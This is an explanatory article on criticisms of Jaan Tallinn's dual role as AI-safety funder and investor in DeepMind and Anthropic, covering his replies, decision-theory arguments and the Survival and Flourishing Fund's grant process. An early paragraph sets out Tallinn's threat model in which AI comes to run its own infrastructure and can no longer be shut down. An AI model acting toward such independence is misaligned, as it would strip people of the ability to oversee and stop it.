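# Criticisms of Jaan Tallinn's role in AI safety and his responses

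## Jaan Tallinn's work on AI risk and his investment in DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then the internet telephone service Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.5 billion. Since 2009 he has worked mainly on the risk that artificial intelligence will lead to human extinction. He funds people who study that risk and has also invested in companies that build the technology. Many people find it hard to understand why he does both, and some hold it against him.

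Tallinn became interested in AI risk in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, when he came across the blog essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He wrote software to scrape the roughly one thousand essays and put them in order, as he told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in an interview recorded in late April 2026. In March 2009 he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in an airport restaurant in San Francisco, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He arrived sceptical, tested the argument and found no flaws in it. He gave money and then publicly backed the argument, since some people who won't listen to a blogger will listen to a founder of Skype. He helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Hugh Price. A couple of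 years later he and the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity could never recover. In Tallinn's account, AI could cause such a catastrophe without malice. Companies would hand over more and more work to AI, including building data centres and designing the next AI, because people are slower. Eventually the AI could maintain and extend its own infrastructure, and would no longer need humans. He told Hsu that data centres would then compete with farms for land, and that the farms would lose. By that stage, nobody could shut the AI down, just as nobody could shut down COVID. He thinks the world is being pushed this way by the AI race, in which companies and states compete to build the most capable AI first and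 any that slow down alone are put at a disadvantage.

### The stake in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011. He told Nathan Labenz in *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023) that he had to approach Hassabis at a conference, and that they eventually became friends.

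Tallinn has called it misleading to describe DeepMind, as people sometimes do, as a company that he and the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel funded, as if the two had launched it together. He took no part in the Series A, a start-up's first large funding round from outside investors. His fund bought shares in the next two rounds and, by his account, ended up with about 1% of the company, though he did not give the price he paid. He also became an investor director, a board member representing the shareholders. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which was Google's largest European acquisition up to then, according to Edge.

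Pulse calculated that Thiel's fund would have received around $164 million at the reported price of $600 million for DeepMind. At that price, Tallinn's 1% was worth about $6 million. Thiel's holding was about 27 times as large, and Hassabis called Thiel the first "major" investor.

The timing of Tallinn's investment in DeepMind matters more than the amount. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn's experience as a DeepMind investor first ignited his concerns. But according to both Tallinn and Semafor, the concerns came first, and he met Yudkowsky about two years before he met Hassabis. This makes his position harder to defend, because he already believed AI was dangerous when he invested.

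### The charge

In its strongest form, the criticism is that a small group of people became convinced that human-level AI could kill everyone, then gave money, contacts and credibility to a company whose whole purpose was to build it. They did this when the idea had so little respectability that Thiel liked it partly for being contrarian. On this view, if they had stayed away, the field might have started later and the world might have had more time to prepare.

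People worried about AI risk had close ties to DeepMind, as funders and, in Legg's case, as a co-founder. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) that DeepMind grew out of a talk Legg gave in 2009. Legg predicted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about 2030, and warned that it might do things nobody could control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg, half laughing, turned the question back on the room. A former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that Legg was also an early member of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging.

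Critics on internet forums usually make this charge against Yudkowsky. His writing drew many people into AI, and the critics say he helped both DeepMind and OpenAI come into existence. Some people in the same circles think the outcome was good. They believe somebody was going to build AGI, and that a company with DeepMind's culture was a better candidate than a trading firm or a large technology company that had never thought about the risk.

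The fullest version of the criticism concerns DeepMind's later work. Legg set up a technical safety team and a secretive group, nicknamed the "danger team" by some colleagues, that worked directly on AGI. Geoffrey Irving, a safety-minded researcher, arrived from OpenAI and persuaded DeepMind to take large language models seriously. In 2020 he started work on Gopher, its first large language model, and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings of its answers. The Sparrow paper described the work as alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The work also turned out to matter for Gemini, Google's main commercial model. *What just happened?* argues that people at all three leading labs pushed the technology forward and sincerely or half-sincerely called it safety.

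The essay doesn't accuse Tallinn by name. It is about researchers, and Irving started on Gopher six years after Google bought out DeepMind's shareholders. The author also declines to say with confidence that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. The author argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they aim for shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that lets them carry on.

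One part of the essay does apply to an investor, though. The essay warns against trusting arguments about what would have happened had someone not acted (for example, had Tallinn not invested), because there are many such counterfactuals and a person who wants to be close to something important will tend to choose one that justifies it.

Without Tallinn's 1% stake, DeepMind would probably still have existed, most plausibly with some other small shareholder or with a slightly earlier sale. The company did need money in the years before the sale. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found it too expensive and too mainstream, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis resented the time that fundraising took, and the strain led to the sale. Anyone who invested after the first round and before 2014 therefore supplied money the company was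 short of, which counts against Tallinn. In his favour, DeepMind had several potential buyers. Facebook offered more than Google did, and Elon Musk, already an investor, also tried to buy the company.

The effect of Tallinn's credibility is harder to estimate. Having a founder of Skype on the board may have reassured other investors or recruits, but it may equally have made no difference, given that Peter Thiel was also an investor.

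### Voice and displacement

One reason Tallinn has given for investing in research labs he considers dangerous is to influence them, not to profit. He told Labenz that he used his reputation to gain access and tried to own "just enough to have a voice", because he didn't want to accelerate the companies directly. His pitch to founders was that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he could walk away from a profit when a venture capitalist with clients could not. For example, he wouldn't push founders to sign a defence contract they felt uneasy about.

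Tallinn told Semafor that his other reason for investing is to "displace money that doesn't care." The publication put his total investments at more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups. A company sells a limited number of shares in a round, so when a worried investor buys some, fewer are left for indifferent investors. The founders then have one fewer person demanding growth above all else.

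These reasons are in some tension. If every dollar from Tallinn replaced a dollar the company would have raised anyway, his money accelerated nothing, and he should have bought as large a stake as he could. But he kept his stake small and told Labenz that he "always had this dilemma" about acceleration, so he evidently thought that at least some of his money was extra. That was a reasonable thing to think about a company struggling to raise funds, but it means that displacement alone can't justify the DeepMind investment. With about 1% of the shares, he also displaced only about 1% of the money from investors who didn't care about safety.

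By the spring of 2023, Tallinn had concluded that his attempt to have a voice in AI labs had failed. FLI had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign. (Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy.) "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He said the people running the labs worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the worry. In the interview with Labenz, he similarly complained that people at the labs talked sensibly about the need to coordinate and be careful, but that the missing component was always "when".

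He now favoured a government limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. This was a large change of mind, because investing in a company to gain a voice assumes that it will do the right thing if the right person has influence there. His call for a legal cap suggests that he no longer expected this, even from companies whose leaders agreed about the danger.

When Tallinn said "Plan A failed," he conceded that his presence hadn't steered the companies. That concession doesn't address his critics' claim that his presence helped the companies advance.

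### Hassabis's plan to spend a lead on safety

Three years later, Tallinn gave a fuller explanation of why the plan didn't work, at least at DeepMind. He told Hsu's podcast that, for a while, Hassabis's strategy was for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead over everyone else in AI, then stop at some point and use the lead to make the technology safe.

A leading AI company can pause for safety work and stay first only if it is far enough ahead. With a three-year lead, it can halt for most of that time, but with a three-month lead, it can halt for only three months. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since entered the field, and because researchers and ideas move freely among the companies, none of them stays far ahead for long. Tallinn said that a company that stops now just drops out of the race while the others continue.

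According to the *Book review*'s summary of Mallaby's history, Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI developers in a single team, something like the Manhattan Project. DeepMind had a safety board meant to keep its work safe, and Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard the company's plans at a board meeting held at SpaceX. They then helped to start OpenAI, DeepMind's first serious competitor, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

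The plan itself may have been part of the trouble, since a promise to get far ahead of everyone and then behave well reassures only people who trust whoever makes it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator", and OpenAI began as a "countervailing force" to Google, as Windows Central reported. If outsiders saw it that way, the pursuit of a safe lead gave them a motive to take that lead away. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced and puts much of the blame on Musk and on OpenAI's Sam Altman, which seems fair, given how large a part personal grievance plays in the story.

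Tallinn blames the failure of his strategy on the arrival of three competitors, but he led the first funding round of one of them, Anthropic. OpenAI had been competing with DeepMind for years by then, so DeepMind's lead was probably already past saving. Even so, his investment added to the competition he blames.

The history also shows a flaw in the idea of voice that has little to do with Tallinn's skill at using it. A director's advice is useful only if the company is free to follow it. DeepMind had that freedom in its early years, when Tallinn was a director and the company had no close rival, but its systems were then nowhere near dangerous, so there was no reason yet to slow down. By the time there was a reason, Google owned the company and competitors were close behind.

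While Tallinn had a voice at DeepMind, the decisions on record came from other people. Hassabis turned Facebook down after concluding that Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality, and chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. According to the *Book review*, Suleyman pressed Google harder than DeepMind's other leaders for an ethics and safety board, but lacked the political skill to achieve much with it. The founders also didn't need an investor to tell them that AGI might be dangerous, since Legg had been lecturing on the subject before Tallinn met Hassabis.

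Tallinn may have strengthened Hassabis's resolve in conversations that nobody wrote down, and he finds it encouraging that Hassabis called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. But Hassabis had planned from early on to stop and spend time on safety, so the call is weak evidence that Tallinn persuaded him. Tallinn doesn't claim much influence either. He said on Hsu's podcast that if a company doesn't want to do a thing, "I don't think I can make them to ..."

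On this evidence, the DeepMind investment probably did little to speed the company up, and nobody can point to a decision that the investment made safer. Its clearest effect was on Tallinn's own position. He told Labenz that getting into other AI companies became easier once he was an investor in DeepMind and then a board member.

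## Leading Anthropic's first funding round

Tallinn invested in Anthropic at its start in 2021, just after Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues had left OpenAI to found the rival company. Amodei approached Tallinn and other potential investors early that year, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). On 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A led by Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to AI safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic didn't say how much of the money was Tallinn's own. About a year later, Anthropic announced that he had invested again, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

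A lead investor normally agrees on the price and terms with the founders and often joins the board. Tallinn turned down the board seat. He said on Hsu's podcast that he saw it as a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work at FLI.

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that it sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO ever. The shares closed that day at $97.17. On the morning of the IPO, *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) put Tallinn's assets at €15.5 billion (about $17 billion), up from €10.3 billion a few months before. Anthropic accounts for most of his wealth, according to the Estonian business daily Äripäev, which compiles the country's rich list.

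### The case against investing

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, made a detailed case against Anthropic in 2025. Ellen argues that the company's founders had in effect been "moderate accelerationists" all along, because they kept choosing actions that sped up AI and giving safety as the reason.

The earliest evidence comes from OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, at a time when people in the field thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually, but Amodei overruled them with the backing of OpenAI's other leaders. In January 2020, a majority of Anthropic's seven future founders published a paper on scaling laws, the regular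 way a language model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. Ellen says the paper pointed every competitor towards the same method.

Amodei's circle answered that somebody would build these models anyway, and that a careful team that got there first could use its lead to make them safe. This is close to Hassabis's failed plan for DeepMind. Ellen doubts that somebody would have built them anyway. Drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, he points out that Google's leaders declined to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Chinese companies also waited. On his account, Anthropic then repeated the pattern by presenting itself as the safety-first company while competing on capabilities. Ellen acknowledges that his analysis is not balanced.

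Ellen's original argument was mostly about researchers and mentioned Tallinn only as one of several sympathetic billionaires who had invested. When Tallinn replied, Ellen criticised him directly. He suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and could have lost much of its support if the wider safety community had also refused to back it. An investment also looks like an endorsement, and may make it socially harder for the investor to criticise the company in public. Ellen thought it would have been better if everyone concerned had coordinated to prevent another AGI company from starting. He accepted that the community would then have alienated the founders and lost both its influence over them and the financial gains.

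Ellen also thinks Anthropic drifted from internal research towards commercial work for Amazon and the military. But the direction was visible in 2021, which weakens this complaint against an investor. Anthropic's funding announcement listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among the team's past work. Anthropic said the money would pay for computationally intensive research on large-scale systems, and Amodei spoke of building more capable AI and then deploying it. Tallinn wasn't misled about what he was funding, so he also can't defend the investment by saying that the company changed afterwards.

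### Wei Dai said no

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, also had an opportunity to invest in Anthropic but declined. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or its views on safety, or to be personally involved in something he thought made an existential catastrophe more likely. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

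None of these reasons depends on whether his refusal would have slowed Anthropic down, so arguing that the company would have found the money elsewhere doesn't refute them. A person can decline to take part in something harmful even when they know it will go ahead.

Tallinn agrees that the signal was a real problem. It gave him pause at the time, and he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, before going ahead. In 2025, he said that a world in which he had declined doesn't seem obviously better, though the difference might still become apparent.

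Ellen suggested that investors who fear a company will do harm, but expect others to fund it anyway, could publish those fears before investing. Engineers thinking of joining would then know what to watch for. Tallinn answered that he almost never has such fears about a start-up outside AI. He thinks so many venture capitalists dismiss AI risk because they are too used to companies doing good to treat AI as an exception. He didn't take up the proposal itself, which is a pity, because it would have taken him little effort. The people Anthropic was recruiting in 2021 could see that someone well known for worrying about AI was leading the round, but not that he had hesitated.

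On the whole, the investment hasn't kept Tallinn from criticizing AI labs. He told Semafor in 2023 that his plan for the labs had failed, when he was already a large shareholder in one of them, and he supports a moratorium that would probably reduce the value of his shares. He is gentler about Anthropic. On Hsu's podcast, he praised its self-restraint and guessed that it was more consensus-based than its rivals. That may be his honest opinion, and he may be right, but Wei Dai worried that a shareholder can't easily tell whether owning shares has shaped such an opinion.

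### What Tallinn says in reply

Tallinn describes his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He says he is open to improving it if the new version accounts for how easily AI founders raise money, how his giving depends on his wealth, and when that giving is needed most.

His main point is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he had stayed out, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they did several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He is certain that the founders could have raised the same amount, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understands it, they came to people like him because they didn't want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy.

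This argument is persuasive about the amount raised. Schmidt's investment shows that at least one rich technologist from outside the safety community was willing to invest, and Ellen came to think that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. But Tallinn's explanation of why the founders chose him also implies that they valued his money more than a venture capitalist's. If they wanted patient investors who shared their worries, they had few to choose from. Somebody else could have supplied the $124 million, but perhaps on terms the founders liked less.

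Tallinn's defence is also hard to reconcile with what he says about the AI race. If his money kept profit-seekers from shaping Anthropic's early strategy, the company should have been freer to be careful. Yet he told Hsu that, until recently, AI companies "don't really have much free will", because each has to release the best model it can as quickly as possible. If competition dictates what a company does regardless of who owns it, displacing indifferent investors achieves little. If ownership does matter, Anthropic's first owners are partly responsible for some of what it does. Tallinn can take a position in between, but then he can claim only a modest benefit from displacing other investors.

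Tallinn also argues that profits from the investment help fund AI safety, because he gives away more as his net worth rises. He adds that his donations are needed most if AI advances fast, which is also when shares in a leading AI company would be worth most. Unlike ordinary shares in a supermarket chain, for example, they therefore work like insurance, giving him more to donate when the danger is greatest.

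Insurance is a good reason to hold AI shares in general, but a weaker reason to lead a Series A. Someone who buys a large listed company's shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money to spend, whereas a Series A pays for the company's research. If that research raises the risk being insured against, the investment is worse insurance. How much worse depends on how easily Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, so this part of the reply depends on the first part.

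Ellen asked whether the safety work that Tallinn's money supported, in and around the companies, had made up for the extra development and competition. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question. He calls the general problem "sign uncertainty", which means knowing that an action will have an effect but not whether the effect will be good or bad.

### One refusal or many

Tallinn made a larger concession when he called the criticism fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, the view that one should choose as if setting the policy of everyone who reasons the same way. Under causal decision theory, the more usual view, one should consider only what one's own act will cause. The two theories can lead to very different conclusions about an investment that somebody else would probably have made.

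Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Tallinn alone refuses to invest, there is a 95% chance that venture capital replaces his money with no delay and a 5% chance that Anthropic starts six months late. His refusal then delays Anthropic by an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. Now suppose that all the safety-minded investors refuse to invest and the safety-minded engineers refuse to work there. Suppose also that this lowers the chance of full replacement to 60%, and that Anthropic otherwise starts twelve months late. The average delay is then 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months, sixteen times as long.

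| Who refuses (all figures invented) | Chance of full replacement | Delay otherwise | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn alone | 95% | 6 months | 0.3 months |
| All safety-minded investors and recruits | 60% | 12 months | 4.8 months |

Most of the gap comes from the fall in replacement. If venture capital could still replace everything with 95% probability, the joint refusal would cause a delay of only 0.6 months. Tallinn is probably right that investors were replaceable even as a group. Engineers were harder to replace. Anthropic still had only about 40 people at the time of its second round, so losing a few good ones would have hurt. Tallinn grants that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped the company with its initial recruiting. If so, his name helped Anthropic in a way that a venture capitalist's money could not have.

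The 4.8-month delay would also apply only to Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google would have carried on. If each month without Anthropic slowed the leading edge of AI by a tenth of a month (another invented figure), the joint refusal would delay AI by about two weeks. That might be worth having, but everyone who worries about AI would have given up the proceeds, not just Tallinn. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees now hold more than $10 million each. Some of them would have given part of that money to safety work, so a critic who counts the delay from everyone's refusal also has to count everyone's forgone donations.

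Wei Dai, whose refusal had prompted Tallinn's remark, didn't want to rely on FDT for support, although he had devised updateless decision theory, an earlier theory of the same family. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He guessed that the group of people whose choices are correlated with one's own is tiny, and might consist of little more than copies of oneself in other possible universes. People differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their intuitions about AI, all of which affect their decisions.

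Tallinn answered that he uses "FDT" casually to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him, and that Wei Dai is plausibly one of those people. But this example counts against him, because both men were worried about AI and thought about the same investment, yet they made opposite choices. His stronger point is that his policy has in fact moved together with those of Moskovitz and FLI.

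The objection doesn't depend on FDT, because the people involved could have talked to one another. Tallinn talked to Yudkowsky and Soares before he invested, and Moskovitz took advice from Holden Karnofsky, who directed much of Moskovitz's giving. In a circle that small, a lead investor who refused and said why could have changed other people's minds. Nobody knows how many, but the value of his refusing was probably well above the 0.3 months in the example and well below the 4.8.

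### Shares that nobody could sell

The plan to invest and give away the proceeds is also difficult to carry out because shares in a private company are hard to sell. When asked in 2025 whether he had managed to take any profit out of Anthropic, Tallinn replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that the policy "does not work too well" if very little time remains.

This seriously weakens the insurance argument. His giving is supposed to matter most if AI moves fast, but if it moves fast enough, the danger arrives before anyone can turn the shares into grants. The plan works best if AI advances quickly enough to make the shares valuable but slowly enough to leave time to spend the money.

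The flotation, five and a half years after the Series A, has eased the problem. Early shareholders usually have to wait some months after a flotation before they can sell, but Tallinn can now expect to sell his shares on a scale that was not possible before. In April 2026 he said on Hsu's podcast that dangerous AI was probably years away, not decades, and that he mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a report that expected it around that year. By that forecast, most of the money will become available near the end of the period in which it could help.

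The amount also still depends on Anthropic. Äripäev thought in September that his fortune could reach €25–30 billion in 2027, depending on Anthropic's share price. As long as he holds the shares, his budget for AI safety grows when Anthropic sells more of its product. Selling the shares steadily would weaken that link but give up some of the insurance.

### A small investor who led the round

In 2023 Tallinn told Labenz that he kept his stakes small to avoid accelerating AI companies. That fits his investment in DeepMind but not Anthropic, where he led the first round and invested again in the second. He may have put in much less than $124 million, and his percentage of the company may have been modest, but a lead investor also settles the terms and gives other investors some reassurance that somebody has already examined the company and decided to invest. Someone whose chief concern was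 to avoid accelerating Anthropic would have let another investor lead.

Displacement is a better defence. If Tallinn wanted to keep investors who were indifferent to safety from shaping Anthropic's early strategy, leading the round made sense, and a token stake would have been useless. That is a coherent reason for what he did in 2021, but he can't also cite the small size of his investments as evidence that he was careful about acceleration. The argument about small investments fits other companies, and Anthropic was already the most important exception when he made that argument to Labenz.

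Tallinn's refusal of a board seat further weakens the argument that investing gave him a voice. At Anthropic, unlike at DeepMind, he gave up the formal position from which an investor can question managers and vote on their plans. He had a decent reason, since a director owes duties to the company and FLI was likely to campaign against what the company wanted. But refusing the seat removed only part of the conflict, because he still owned the shares and most of his fortune came to depend on them.

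In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, which gave Tallinn a chance to use whatever informal power he had. He was delighted by the decision, called it the first serious counterexample to the view that AI companies won't regulate themselves, and hoped it would relieve the pressure on other companies. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part, he said "not directly". He explained that the board had grown, so each stakeholder had less and less voice, and that things now moved too fast for somebody who didn't live nearby to follow.

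Defenders of the investment can still cite Mythos, a model that Anthropic decided was too risky to release widely. They can argue that Anthropic showed some restraint, and that it might not have if its first backers had been ordinary venture capitalists rather than people worried about AI. But Anthropic also built Mythos, with a head start that Tallinn helped to fund. The flotation will probably reduce his influence further, since Anthropic now answers to public shareholders, few of whom invested to slow it down.

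## One donor's influence over AI safety research

Tallinn defends his investments partly by pointing out that he spends the proceeds on AI safety work. That giving has also drawn criticism. Many organisations in the field are small nonprofits, and if they depend largely on his money, they may hesitate to offend him and may repeat his mistakes.

### How much he gives

Much of the money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has made grants since 2019. The 2019 to 2024 totals below are sums of the rounds listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure comes from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2026 figure is SFF's estimate.

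| Year | SFF grants |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $20–40 million (estimate) |

Some of this came from other people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, as a second funder in early 2021. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants. By 2025 Tallinn was the only funder.

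Tallinn also gives a lot outside SFF. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) lists $51 million in grants for 2024, about twice SFF's total for that year. Remmelt Ellen put SFF's grants at $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024 (the second figure is closer to SFF's total for 2023) and asked Tallinn why SFF's advisers sometimes couldn't make grants they wanted to make. Tallinn answered that about half of his giving doesn't appear on SFF's page, which fits the 2024 totals. He attributed the limits on SFF's grants to cryptocurrency prices and to shares he couldn't sell.

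Cryptocurrency prices affected Tallinn's minimum giving because he had pledged to donate, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least the value of 20,000 ether at that year's lowest price. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports that the pledge came to $14.4 million in 2021 and that he gave $22 million. By 2024 the pledge had risen to $42 million. He gave more than he pledged in both years, but a fall in the value of his portfolio could still affect groups that depend on his donations.

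Tallinn's share of the field's funding is hard to state, because people disagree about what counts as AI safety. The other very large donor is Dustin Moskovitz, who gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*, a machine-written and therefore shaky source, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at about $50 million in 2024. It also estimates that 86% of the $51 million Tallinn gave that year went to AI safety, which would be about $44 million. If these figures are roughly right, the two donors gave similar amounts to the field. A broader count makes Tallinn's share much smaller. He told Hsu that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on building AI, and his $51 million is about 5% of $1 billion.

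His share is probably larger among nonprofits outside the AI companies. One reader of his 2024 overview thanked him for funding "perhaps a majority" of the worthwhile attempts to avert disaster. Critics worry about one donor funding so much of this work.

Tallinn's 2024 grants were small compared with his wealth, at about 0.3% of the roughly $17 billion he was worth on the morning of Anthropic's flotation. That comparison is a little unfair, since he was less rich in 2024 and much of his wealth was in shares he couldn't easily sell. His influence could grow a great deal. Giving away 5% of $17 billion in a year would amount to $850 million, close to his upper estimate for the whole field. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the money away before dangerous AI arrives, Tallinn said he didn't, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious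 what to spend it on.

SFF recommended more than 80 grants in 2025. The largest recipients were:

- the AI Futures Project ($2.04 million), which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*
- the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million)
- Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI ($1.61 million)
- SecureDNA ($1.5 million), which works on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences
- Lightcone Infrastructure ($1.31 million), which runs the LessWrong forum and Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley where people in the field meet

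These five received just under a quarter of the money.

### How the S-process divides the money

Tallinn delegates much of the choice of grants to advisers called recommenders, through a method called the S-process. One participant recalled that the funders choose the recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve, with six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. They included Nathan Labenz, who had interviewed Tallinn in 2023, and Nate Soares, whom Tallinn had consulted before investing in Anthropic.

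Tallinn explained the steps in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). Each recommender studies the applicants and gives each one three numbers, which define a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. The recommenders then compare and debate their ratings, and can change their minds or continue to disagree. Tallinn looks at the debates and rates the recommenders in a similar way, by how much he values passing the next dollar through each of them.

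A program then hands out simulated money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender Tallinn currently values most, then to the applicant that recommender currently values most. The recommenders don't know their budgets in advance, so their ratings have to make sense for both small and large sums.

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 to give, two recommenders named Mari and Jon, and two applicants: a laboratory and a campaign group. The scores below are invented, and the money is allocated in steps of $100,000 instead of $1,000.

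| Value of each step | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari on the laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Mari on the campaign group | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Jon on the laboratory | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Jon on the campaign group | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Tallinn on giving through Mari | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Tallinn on giving through Jon | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Tallinn values Mari's first step at 10 and Jon's at 9, so the first $100,000 goes through Mari, who gives it to the laboratory. He values Mari's second step at 8, less than Jon's first, so the next $100,000 goes through Jon, who gives it to the campaign group. The last $100,000 goes through Mari, because Tallinn values Jon's second step at only 5. She values a second grant to the laboratory at 6 and one to the campaign group at 2, so she gives it to the laboratory. The laboratory ends up with $200,000 and the campaign group with $100,000.

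If Tallinn swaps his scores for Mari and Jon, the result reverses and the campaign group gets $200,000, even though neither recommender has changed an opinion about either applicant. Tallinn can therefore redirect a good deal of money just by deciding which recommenders to trust.

The campaign group would still get its first $100,000 even if Mari rated it at zero, because Jon's enthusiasm is enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

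Tallinn keeps other powers. He publishes his priorities, though recommenders may depart from them. He can adjust the amounts at the end and make grants that the process didn't endorse. Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process and runs Lightcone, said in a conversation published by Chen (*Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*) that the funder moves last and can withdraw after seeing where the money would go. He considers this a strength because the funder can check whether anyone is gaming the system.

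The 2025 results suggest how much these choices matter. SFF had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2–4 million each. The three freedom recommenders directed $14 million, about 41% of the total, while the three fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. The split depended on the recommenders' own curves as well as Tallinn's trust in them, so it only partly reflects his preferences. Still, a researcher who cares mainly about discrimination by today's AI systems could reasonably conclude that the fund isn't meant for them.

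### Would anyone offend him?

The most personal criticism is that Tallinn owns a large stake in Anthropic and funds organisations that ought to be able to criticise it. A director who relies on his money to cover salaries might soften a report on Anthropic, even if Tallinn never complained about one. Such self-censorship is hard to prove or refute because nobody can count the reports that people decided not to write.

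In 2025, the year Ellen publicly criticised Anthropic and Tallinn, SFF recommended $200,000 for his programme, AI Safety Camp. All of it came from the freedom track rather than the main track, so a system that needed broad agreement might have left the camp unfunded. SFF also recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks how AI companies handle safety, and its large grant to MIRI supports people who want an international treaty to halt the AI race. Tallinn is evidently willing to fund work that could cost him money as a shareholder. But Ellen may be braver than most, and a new organisation without his reputation has more to lose.

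Habryka also criticises SFF while taking its money, although he mostly complains about its managers. He told Chen that they are risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants to allow. By his account, they introduced a permanent ban on funding anyone who seems to advocate violence, even through a joke told by a fictional character. He thinks such rules frighten people and invite political attacks.

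Habryka's more serious complaint concerns speculation grants, which let trusted people hand out money quickly between rounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that he had received $200,000 to give away this way (Aaronson, 2022). According to Habryka, SFF suddenly blocked these grants to all advocacy organisations during a recent round, after about 25 groups had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was planning a rival platform, so he had a reason to stress SFF's faults, but the episode shows the danger of relying on a single source, since one decision by a small board left many organisations short at the same time.

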